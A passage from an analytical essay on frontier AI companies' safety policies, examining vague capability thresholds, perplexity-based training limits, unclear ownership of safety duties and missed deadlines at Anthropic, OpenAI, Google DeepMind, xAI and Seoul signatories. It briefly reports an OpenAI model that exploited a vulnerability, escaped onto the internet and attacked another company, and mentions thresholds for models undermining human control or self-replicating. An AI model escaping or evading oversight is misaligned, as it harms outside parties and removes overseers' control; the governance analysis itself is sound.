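or about five months. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later but was less capable, scored only 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error.

Whether a 5.8-point jump is double the usual pace depends on the period over which Anthropic measures it. The table assumes that the previous model was exactly on the line and that progress returned to its usual pace after the jump.

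| Period | Usual progress | Progress with the jump | Pace compared with usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 points | 8.1 points | 3.6 times |
| 6 months | 6.8 points | 12.6 points | 1.9 times |
| 12 months | 13.6 points | 19.4 points | 1.4 times |

Under these assumptions, the pace is more than double over any period shorter than about five months and less than double over any longer one. The outside analysis *Over eight months of progress in two* focused on the short period and examined whether a faster trend had begun. Anthropic defines doubling over a year, which favours the more cautious reading of a single jump. Repeated jumps would call for a different reading, but one model isn't enough to tell whether this jump is isolated or the first of several.

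Anthropic also has to choose what counts as the usual pace. To meet the threshold in its policy, progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest extended pace it has seen without significant help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress on the public index accelerated by 90% starting in April 2024. If Anthropic counts the period since then as free of significant AI help, the threshold would be double the faster pace, or 3.8 times the pace before the acceleration. The threshold also depends on the measure used, since growth in METR's time horizon, which is based on the length of tasks that models can complete, accelerated by only 40% in 2024.

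The threshold also requires that automated research could plausibly account for much of the doubling. The 2024 acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good outputs), so progress can nearly double for other reasons. Companies could investigate the cause by asking staff how much faster they work with AI. A reader of Redwood Research's blog suggested that outsiders draft the survey they would like companies to give their researchers. Such a survey would measure how productive staff think they are, which is not the same as progress. For example, if a project is half coding and half waiting for experiments, and AI doubles the speed of the coding, the project takes 75% of the original time, which makes it 1.33 times as fast. Even if AI made the coding instantaneous, the project would only go twice as fast.

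*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two judgements that Anthropic published a day apart. On 9 November 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the report on the model's tests and risks), Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, in an amended prospectus for investors, it wrote that the company had met the threshold. It based the second judgement on its general pace of progress and the models it expected to build, not on the behaviour of its existing ones.

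Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. Anthropic's policy allows for this because it counts an expected doubling. Acting on a forecast is cautious because waiting for proof could mean acting too late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast the way they could check a test score, and they would have had just as little evidence to assess if Anthropic had forecast the opposite.

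The difference between the two verdicts could also affect Anthropic's obligations. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as a model that crosses this threshold. It is unclear whether this requirement applies if the company has crossed the threshold but none of its models has.

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Version 3.4 does not require a pause at this threshold, except under commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's plan for the threshold is to do security research, log AI development, assess alignment, attack its own safeguards and publish risk reports.

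A month earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated some parts of the work. Anthropic's research may have been speeding up more than Google's, or Anthropic may have used a lower bar and counted acceleration it expected. Google's threshold does not specify a number, so its wording cannot settle which explanation is right.

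### Whether sharper lines are possible

Companies can reply that the science of testing AI is not yet good enough to support precise thresholds. Anthropic writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it admitted that capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

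Test scores make poor permanent thresholds. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating. A threshold of 85% would have separated GPT-3 from GPT-4 but could not have distinguished GPT-4 from the stronger models that followed.

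A real incident can be just as hard to classify. In July 2026, experts disagreed about whether an OpenAI model had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks, as Fortune reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the model had exploited an unknown vulnerability, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. He argued that if that wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more serious vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. They disagreed about what the threshold meant, so more testing alone would not have resolved the dispute.

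The reply is much stronger on evidence, where good tests may not exist yet, than on harm. Without better tests, a company can still say how many deaths it considers severe and what probability of them it would accept, although it may struggle to show that it stays within that limit. OpenAI and xAI have already given figures for deaths and damage.

Companies can also decide in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not "rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in one case. Google applies the same standard to its new threshold for models that might evade oversight, treating a model as having reached the threshold if Google cannot rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. People still have to decide what it takes to rule something out, but doubt now counts in favour of more caution. Google's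 use of the standard is limited, and the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that the framework as a whole still relies on internal judgement.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more exact measure. He wants AI companies to agree on common limits that none of them will cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better. He would base the limits on perplexity, "and other measurements". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns from a huge collection of text and code. For each token (a word or fragment of a word), the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Its loss over N tokens is

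loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, if the logarithms are natural ones. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

At the time of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's models had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) on the company's private code. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1), according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2.0).

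The proposal would remove much of the ambiguity about evidence, at least within one company, because anyone who runs the same test on the same model gets the same number. It doesn't specify the harm or the ability. Pachocki argues for a general measure because he doesn't know what the new abilities will be and companies may not be testing for them. This is a fair reason, since a test for a particular danger cannot detect one that nobody thought of. The condition for going past the limit is less exact than the limit. Pachocki calls it "a certain concrete milestone" and gives the example of a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

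Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. A model that splits the passage into 130 tokens has a loss of 1.00 per token, while one that splits it into 180 has 0.72 and seems much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised another on 4 December that it would not solve, which is that each company measures its loss on its own private code.

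Kaplan's more serious objection would remain even if every company used the same test. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The Rupture Brief explains that this 15.5-point gap opened after pretraining. If the index still uses the scale on which Anthropic's models gained 13.6 points a year, the gap equals more than a year of progress, and perplexity fails to capture nearly all of it.

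This objection applies to a limit on perplexity alone. Pachocki also proposed other measurements, but he hasn't specified them, and they would have to capture what perplexity misses. Otherwise, Kaplan argues, companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Every company could then stay within the limit while its models became more capable.

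## Commitments with no clear owner

Even if AI companies agreed on an exact limit, someone would have to stop work when a model reached it. Directive ambiguity is the room for interpretation in turning a general goal into specific instructions. For example, a company's goal of keeping its models' risks acceptable leaves open who tests the models and who can stop a launch. Two companies could have the same goal and the same capability threshold, yet only one might have decided this.

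A commitment can fail because its wording makes the action optional, because the company assigns the duty to nobody in particular, or because the person responsible lacks the authority or resources to perform it. Each problem needs a different fix. Changing "may" to "will" achieves little unless the company also appoints someone to do the job and gives that person the authority to delay a launch.

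### Optional actions, missing names and weak mandates

xAI's framework of August 2025 has some of the clearest optional wording. As Stelling and colleagues report, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable". Its draft from February had committed it to notify law enforcement "immediately", but in the August version it only "may notify" them. An employee who does nothing complies with both of the August sentences, so naming an owner would not make them binding.

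Google DeepMind made a similar change. In version 2.0 of its framework, it promised that a model's safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming and revised threat models. In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". The new wording makes the update optional and leaves out who decides whether it is necessary.

Stelling and colleagues accept that this discretion may be pragmatic while nobody knows which safeguards will work. A strict rule to shut a system down could do harm if the alarm were false and many people relied on the system. But a company can keep its discretion and still specify who decides and require that person to record the reasons.

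Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might review a model, joined by "and/or", which left it unclear whether one council could decide alone. Version 3.0 replaced all three with an "appropriate governance function", so an employee with a worrying test result can no longer find a named body to contact in the text. Amazon's framework is more specific. It requires the team that tests for dangerous abilities to report any result above a threshold to the senior vice-president for the model's development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel.

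Microsoft has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but Stelling and colleagues found that its framework did not clearly define the officer's responsibilities. NVIDIA describes risk-management teams with "the authority and expertise to intervene", but does not specify which roles those teams have.

### How vague goals make jobs unclear

When an organisation's goals are vague, employees can be unsure what their jobs involve, even if every post is filled. In *Connecting the Dots in Public Management* (2006), Pandey and Wright examined this link among managers at US state agencies that run programmes such as Medicaid and child welfare. They surveyed all 518 managers who met their criteria, and 274 replied.

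The managers rated three statements about their agency, such as "This organization has clearly defined goals", and three about their own work, such as "I feel certain about how much authority I have". Those who found their agency's goals vague tended to find their own roles unclear (a correlation of 0.48).

Pandey and Wright proposed that goal ambiguity leads to role ambiguity in two ways. Directly, vague or conflicting goals give people little guidance on what to do. Indirectly, they lead to more bureaucracy. Leaders who cannot tell staff what to achieve instead add approvals and standard procedures that prescribe how staff should behave. Staff may then treat the procedures as ends in themselves, and become less certain of their purpose when the procedures conflict with each other or with the results the agency wants. In the statistical model, goal ambiguity and bureaucracy together explained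 41% of the variation in role ambiguity.

The same could happen at an AI company. If it promises to keep risk "acceptable" without defining the term, it may require a sign-off before each launch to show that it takes the promise seriously. Everyone then knows which form to complete, but the person signing it may not know whether to judge the danger or just check that the tests took place.

Frequent changes can also make roles unclear. Pandey and Wright cite a study in which middle managers at a New York social services department blamed unclear roles on vague, irrelevant and continually changing state policies. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Several revisions clarified earlier wording, so the changes may have helped staff as well as burdened them.

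The survey is weak evidence of cause and effect. Pandey and Wright questioned the managers only once, so a manager who was confused about their own job might have concluded that the agency's goals were unclear. The same people answered both sets of questions, and some of the statements were very similar. For example, one statement about the manager's own role was "My job has clear, planned goals and objectives". Pandey and Wright argue that a general bias in how people answered was small, because most of their measures were only weakly related. That argument is less convincing for goal ambiguity and role ambiguity, which had the strongest correlation of all 36 pairs.

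Chun and Rainey used documents because they doubted managers' ratings of their own goals, whereas Pandey and Wright relied on such ratings. That objection is weaker for role ambiguity, because asking managers whether they feel certain of their authority is a sensible way to find out.

The survey also suggests why a safety officer's job could be unclear. Managers who reported more influence from the governor, the legislature and the agency head described vaguer goals, while those who reported more influence from the president and Congress described clearer ones. Pandey and Wright suggest that ambiguity grows when the people with direct control over an agency disagree with each other. A safety officer who answers to a chief executive, a board and investors could be in a similar position. But political influence explained only 9% of the variation in goal ambiguity, so it is at most a small part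 of the explanation.

### Few risk officers and fewer auditors

Companies in high-risk industries such as banking often separate the people who make risk decisions from those who advise and challenge them, and have internal auditors check that the whole system works. Stelling and colleagues looked for these roles in the 12 frameworks they scored.

| Role or body | Highest score | Other companies |
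|---|---|---|
| Named owners for risks | Microsoft, 75% | Nine of 12 at 25% or below |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight at 0%, three at 25% |
| Risk committee of managers | G42, 90% | Nine at 0% |
| Committee that advises on risk | OpenAI, 90% | Meta and Naver at 25%, Anthropic at 10% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven at 0% |
| Risk committee of the board | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine at 10% or below |

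The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Different companies lead on different measures, and none does well on all of them. Anthropic has a risk officer but scores only 25% for a board risk committee, while OpenAI has committees at two levels but scores 0% on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. This seems to conflict with their finding that ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for their procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model. Six scored 75%, partly for stating who makes the decision. The likely explanation is that companies describe the steps leading to a decision more fully than they describe who can block it. Seven companies scored 10% or less for having someone whose role is to challenge management.

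A score of 0% applies only to a company's framework. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA are large listed companies that almost certainly have internal auditors, but they scored 0% because their frameworks give those auditors no role in checking AI risks. As Stelling and colleagues note, banks and nuclear operators have long given auditors such a role, so AI companies could do the same.

### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

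| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named safety official | Responsible Scaling Officer | None | None |
| Who gives advice | Internal experts, other staff and usually outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Not named |
| Who makes the final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "OpenAI Leadership" | "Appropriate governance function" |
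| Who oversees the decision | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Not named |

Google replaced version 3.0 with version 3.1 in April 2026, so the last column describes the older text. Google DeepMind may well have given specific people clear duties internally, but outsiders could not have learned who they were from version 3.0.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards, then recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice or decide "without the SAG's participation". The company's framework makes them responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". The board is a stronger check because it can reverse those decisions, and its safety committee can review them and demand reports. Most of the independent oversight therefore sits above the executives, and it works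 only if the directors hear about a dispute in time.

Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer more duties than either of the other companies gives any one person. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, oversees how the company carries out the policy, and checks that the work has enough resources. The officer also reviews major contracts, handles reports of possible violations, and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". This last duty directly addresses directive ambiguity, because staff who disagree about what a sentence requires can ask the officer.

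Anthropic's current policy also concentrates a lot of power in one officer, who interprets the rules, makes decisions under them and hears complaints that someone has broken them. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer's job was to make decisions or to challenge them. The current policy includes both roles. Anthropic has added some protection against this conflict. Staff can send a complaint to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, and a board member must be among the possible recipients of a complaint about the officer's own conduct.

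### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team for superalignment, its term for getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intentions. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the following four years to solving "the problem of superintelligence alignment".

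The promise looks more precise than most because it contains a number, a period and a purpose, but "compute" can mean either the chips a company has or the amount of calculation they do. If, for example, OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and that number doubled each year, it would have 1.5 million chip-years (one chip running for one year) to use over four years.

| Reading of the promise | Chip-years for alignment | Share of four-year total |
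|---|---|---|
| 20% of all the company's compute as it grows | 300,000 | 20% |
| 20% of the chips secured by July 2023, for all four years | 80,000 | 5.3% |
| 20% of one year's use of those chips, spread over four years | 20,000 | 1.3% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the first reading, although many people understood the promise that way. The other two readings differ by a factor of four. Neither requires a steady pace, so OpenAI could provide almost nothing for the first three years and catch up in the fourth, which ends in July 2027.

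OpenAI named leaders for the research but nobody responsible for supplying them with chips. That matters because every other team also wants chips, so someone has to turn other teams down to keep the promise. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests. Leike wrote publicly that same month that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

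By then Sutskever and Leike had both resigned. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. The promise remained, but no remaining team had leaders with a particular reason to insist on it.

Later in 2024, a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to give 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. OpenAI replied that it had promised at least 20% of the computing power it had obtained by July 2023, spread over "a multi-year period". It said it had always intended the commitment to apply to safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team", and that it was still upholding it.

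The original announcement partly supports this account. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but also wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. Fortune's report and OpenAI's reply could both be true if the superalignment team got little compute and other teams got the rest. But OpenAI's reply loosened the announcement's wording, replacing "superintelligence alignment" with "AI safety", which can include work on today's products, and "four years" with "a multi-year period". OpenAI gave no figure for how much compute it had provided.

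If any safety team's compute counts towards the total, no single team can show that it has received too little. An owner with access to the company's chip allocations could have settled the question by publishing the total each year, but might not have secured more chips. Sutskever was one of the most senior people at OpenAI, and the team reportedly still received too little compute. His position had weakened after he joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, so that conflict may have contributed to the shortage as much as the wording of OpenAI's promise did.

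### A safety officer whom the chief executive can overrule

A named safety officer with clear duties and a good staff helps even if the chief executive can overrule the officer, because someone notices a dangerous test result and makes a recommendation. Whether the company follows that recommendation depends on the chief executive.

Suppose a dangerous result has a 50% chance of reaching the chief executive as a clear recommendation to stop the launch if nobody is responsible for reporting it, and a 90% chance if a named officer is. One chief executive follows 80% of such recommendations, and another follows 10%. An independent officer can stop the launch without anyone else's approval and always does so after spotting the danger.

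| Arrangement | Chance of stopping, willing chief executive | Chance of stopping, unwilling chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| No owner | 40% | 5% |
| Officer whom the chief executive can overrule | 72% | 9% |
| Officer who can stop the launch alone | 90% | 90% |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate that ownership helps most when a company would otherwise overlook a danger, and independence helps most when it knows about the danger and wants to go ahead anyway. The officer in the table is always right, but a real officer with an absolute veto might block safe models and would need some oversight too.

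Anthropic's arrangement is somewhere between the last two rows. The chief executive and the officer together make the "ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. The officer's duty to approve relevant decisions suggests a veto, but the policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the two, or for who appoints and removes the officer. If the chief executive can replace the officer, the chief executive could use that power to get around a veto.

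Who holds the post also matters. In October 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and a co-founder. A chief executive would find it harder to dismiss a co-founder than an ordinary employee, and a senior scientist is better able to judge the evidence. But a chief science officer also has reasons to want the company's research to move quickly that an officer with no other role would not have.

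Anthropic's board is the next check. The chief executive and the officer must share their decisions, the underlying report and internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the board and trust must approve the report themselves when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that it adds little to the risk that other companies already create. Under version 3.4, this requirement applies only if the argument plays "a major role" in the decision. Since the officer makes the judgement calls on interpretation, the officer may decide whether the board and trust must approve the report.

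The trust's powers grew in April 2026, when Anthropic gave it the right to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its planned public share sale, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The same filing puts the voting share of a company owned by the founders at 50.1% on matters that go to shareholders generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The trust is therefore fairly independent of a chief executive acting alone, but less so of the founders and staff acting together.

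Anthropic's own record offers limited evidence about the officer's influence. In October 2024, it disclosed four ways it had fallen short of its policy in the policy's first year, when it already had a Responsible Scaling Officer. For example, some of its tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Two of the four cases involved ambiguous wording, which Anthropic then clarified. It also concluded that it had to track compliance better. This suggests that a company with a named officer can find and admit procedural failures, although Anthropic chose what to disclose. None of the cases involved an officer who wanted to stop a release that the chief executive wanted.

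Such a dispute would be most likely when stopping is expensive. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University similarly expects Anthropic's wider promise to benefit humanity to face its real test when keeping it becomes costly. Anthropic accepted a cost when it paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. The pause is evidence that its leaders were willing to stop, but not that the officer could have forced them to.

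## Missing deadlines, and what happens when there is one

A safety officer with full authority can still put off a task that has no due date. *Time ambiguity* is a lack of clarity about when a goal is due or which milestones an organisation must reach along the way. Companies can avoid much of it by promising to act by a calendar date. They can instead tie a promise to an event, such as training the next model, or give no due date.

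The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine AI companies, reports that Meta has committed to publishing a "model spec", a description of how it intends its models to behave. The spec has no due date, and Meta had not published a detailed one by June 2026. Meta also promised to release test results showing how well its models follow the spec, but only after the spec comes out, so the results have no deadline that Meta could miss.

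Some promises mention timing but set no clear deadline. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic expected to publish updates on its tests and safeguards "at least every 6-12 months". After nine months without an update, it would be late if the limit is six months but not if it is twelve. In its first draft framework, xAI promised to announce material changes to its tests "within a reasonable period".

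### Promises that wait for an event

Companies have a good reason to tie safety work to events rather than dates. Suppose a company thinks a dangerous model could arrive in anywhere from 6 to 30 months, with every month equally likely. If it promises to have safeguards ready in 18 months, the model has an even chance of arriving first. A promise to have them ready before the model arrives works whenever the model arrives, as long as the company recognises it in time.

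Outsiders can check such a promise only if they can see the event. They can usually see a public release, and 17 Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to assess safety "before models and services are made public", according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. But they can't see the start of a training run unless the company announces it. Signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to assess risks before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate", so the weaker wording covers the stage that is harder for outsiders to see.

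Even a release can be hard to identify. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an update to Google's Deep Think, for which Google pointed to safety evaluations of an earlier model. Google later said its further evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If so, people had been using a new frontier model for seven days before Google announced it. The deadline for publishing a model card "with each new model" would have depended on whether the update counted as one.

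A company can combine the two kinds of trigger. In its original policy, Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and every three months. The first trigger catches sudden jumps in scale, and the second catches slower improvements, such as better ways of using an existing model. A fixed schedule also makes small lapses easy to spot, because it sets a deadline that a promise to test "regularly" does not. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Updates Responsible Scaling Policy with Clearer Safety Tiers* reports that the shortcomings Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 included finishing a set of evaluations three days late.

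### Anthropic's promise to define the next safety level

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its best model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. It defined ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 for later, because it expected that definitions written too far ahead "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". It promised to define each level before needing it.

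Anthropic described this promise in at least three ways, the first two in the policy itself and the third in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a separate description of the policy.

| Where the wording appears | What Anthropic would finish | When it would be due |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, general approach | A definition of ASL-4 | "By the time we reach ASL-3" |
| Policy, list of initial commitments | ASL-4 evaluations | Before first training ASL-3 models |
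| *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* | ASL-4 safety measures | Before reaching ASL-3 |

A definition can be a paragraph describing a dangerous ability. An evaluation is a working test for that ability, and safety measures are what the company does if a model passes the test. A company could finish the definition years before the other two.

The event that would make the promise fall due was also unclear. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that "ASL-3" referred primarily to a set of safeguards, though people also used it for a model that needed them. "Reaching ASL-3" could therefore mean building such a model or putting the safeguards in place. One test for an ASL-3 model was a 50% success rate on a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. A model also qualified if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic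 misuse, but Anthropic gave no figure for that.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept its 2023 promise, because its policy did not contain the warning-sign evaluations for ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that in October 2024 Anthropic had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

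Anthropic's reply answers the loosest of the three wordings well. By March 2025 its policy included a higher threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The reply does not show that Anthropic kept the promise to have evaluations ready before training. Anthropic must have had some way of testing whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-4 safeguards, because it announced that it had "ruled out" that need, but Obsolete complained that it had not set out the tests in advance. On safety measures, Obsolete found that the policy did not publicly define ASL-4.

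It is also unclear whether the promise ever came due, because Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It used the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Because the promise had no calendar date, it is also unclear whether the October 2024 revision withdrew it before the training run passed the relevant point or afterward, when Anthropic had already broken it.

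Anthropic had originally promised to write the next test before it had a model whose launch depended on the result. Under the March 2025 replacement, it would add any further thresholds it needed "in parallel with" upgrading a model's safeguards. This let it write the test while preparing the launch, when it would know more about the model and could write a better test.

Anthropic disclosed the change, but it was easy to miss. Obsolete found that the main version history did not clearly mention it, although a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page did. A reader pointed out that the changelog at the end of the policy also mentioned it. It was one of several changes to the policy, which Anthropic has continued to rewrite.

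Obsolete also reported that Anthropic may have missed a commitment with a specific date. TIME had reported, citing Anthropic's general counsel and incorporation documents, that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024. Six months after that date, Anthropic's website listed only four directors. Obsolete could raise this by checking the date and the number of directors, without interpreting any thresholds.

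### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories had to publish their frameworks by the next summit. This deadline was tied to an event, but one that governments controlled and everyone could foresee. The summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, almost nine months after the companies signed.

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February, three days before the deadline, raising the number of signatories from 16 to 20 (MLex, 2025). Some counts use only the original 16, which had months to prepare, and others include all 20.

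The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, graded the original 16 companies and announced the results nine days after the deadline. Ten had failed to meet at least one part of the commitment. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, breaks the results down into six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that had fallen short.

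| Source | Date of evidence | Companies counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project, with ITU's breakdown | February 2025 | 16 original signatories | 6 complied fully, 4 partly, 6 fell short |
| METR | December 2025 | All 20 signatories | 12 had published, 6 had not, 2 had published something related |
| Zhang and colleagues | Based on METR's list | All 20 signatories | 8 had not published |
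| Future of Life Institute | June 2026 | 7 signatories among the 9 companies it grades | 5 had published, 2 had not |

These results suggest compliance rates of 38%, 60%, 60% and 71%, but the rise is not evidence that companies were catching up. The Midas Project judged whether a framework contained what the company had promised, while the other sources mainly counted whether one existed. The Future of Life Institute grades leading companies, so its sample leaves out several of the signatories that published nothing.

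The difference between six and eight missing frameworks comes from IBM and Samsung. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them separately because IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Zhang and colleagues relied on the same list and counted both as failures, which is reasonable because the commitment was to publish a framework for severe risks. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one.

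Sources disagree about whether Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress. In July 2026 the institute wrote that the company had no published framework. METR had not found one either, so the later entry is probably right. By June 2026 both Z.ai and Mistral were almost 16 months late.

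A company can publish a framework on time without implementing it. The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies about implementation and described Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", based on Anthropic's answers. In November 2025 it said the same about xAI, also based on a survey response. In 2026 xAI did not respond, and the institute described its implementation as "in progress". The new description may reflect the missing response more than any change at xAI. The Seoul deadline covered only publication, and companies had no later deadline for showing that their frameworks were in operation.

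### Whether the date produced frameworks

If the deadline caused companies to act, most of them should have published shortly before it and few afterwards. The available counts fit this pattern. According to Bengio and colleagues, the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. If the total was exactly 12, no more than five companies had one at the start of the year. By 19 February, The Midas Project had credited ten of the original signatories with at least partial compliance. Assuming that all ten had published something, at least

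10 − 5 = 5 companies

published in the first seven weeks of the year. METR's list of 12 in December includes ten original signatories and two of the companies that joined in February, Magic and Nvidia. If the ten are the same companies, at most two published for the first time in the rest of the year, and no original signatory did.

This is fairly good evidence that the summit affected when companies published, but weaker evidence that they would not have published without it. Anthropic released its first policy eight months before the Seoul summit, with no outside deadline. The nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had not signed the commitments, published a framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI in July 2025. Without a deadline, some companies might have published later in the year, in which case the deadline brought their frameworks forward by months.

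The February deadline seems to have affected only the reputations of the companies that had nothing ready. The commitment was voluntary and specified no penalty. After the summit, a company that had missed the deadline gained little by publishing in April rather than the following year, because it was late either way. A second deadline for latecomers, or a public list that governments updated every month, would have kept some pressure on them.

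Another reason the Chinese signatories did not publish may be that they are not used to disclosing safety work. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek, which did not sign in Seoul, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without disclosing the results. A publication deadline may have little effect on a company that is not in the habit of publishing, even if it runs the tests.

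### xAI's two dates

xAI's framework illustrates how a company can meet a deadline by postponing the difficult part. The draft from xAI (2025) is dated 10 February, the day the summit opened. For each of six tests of knowledge useful for biological weapons or cyberattacks, it gave the threshold as "X%", followed by an example such as 15% or 30%. xAI wrote that it would choose the tests and set the thresholds in a future version. The figures that Grok 4 exceeded on hacking tests that July were therefore examples, not settled limits.

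The draft also covered only "future models not currently in development". Outsiders did not know which models xAI was developing in February, so they could not tell which model would be the first it covered. xAI had published the draft on time, but it contained little that anyone could yet hold the company to.

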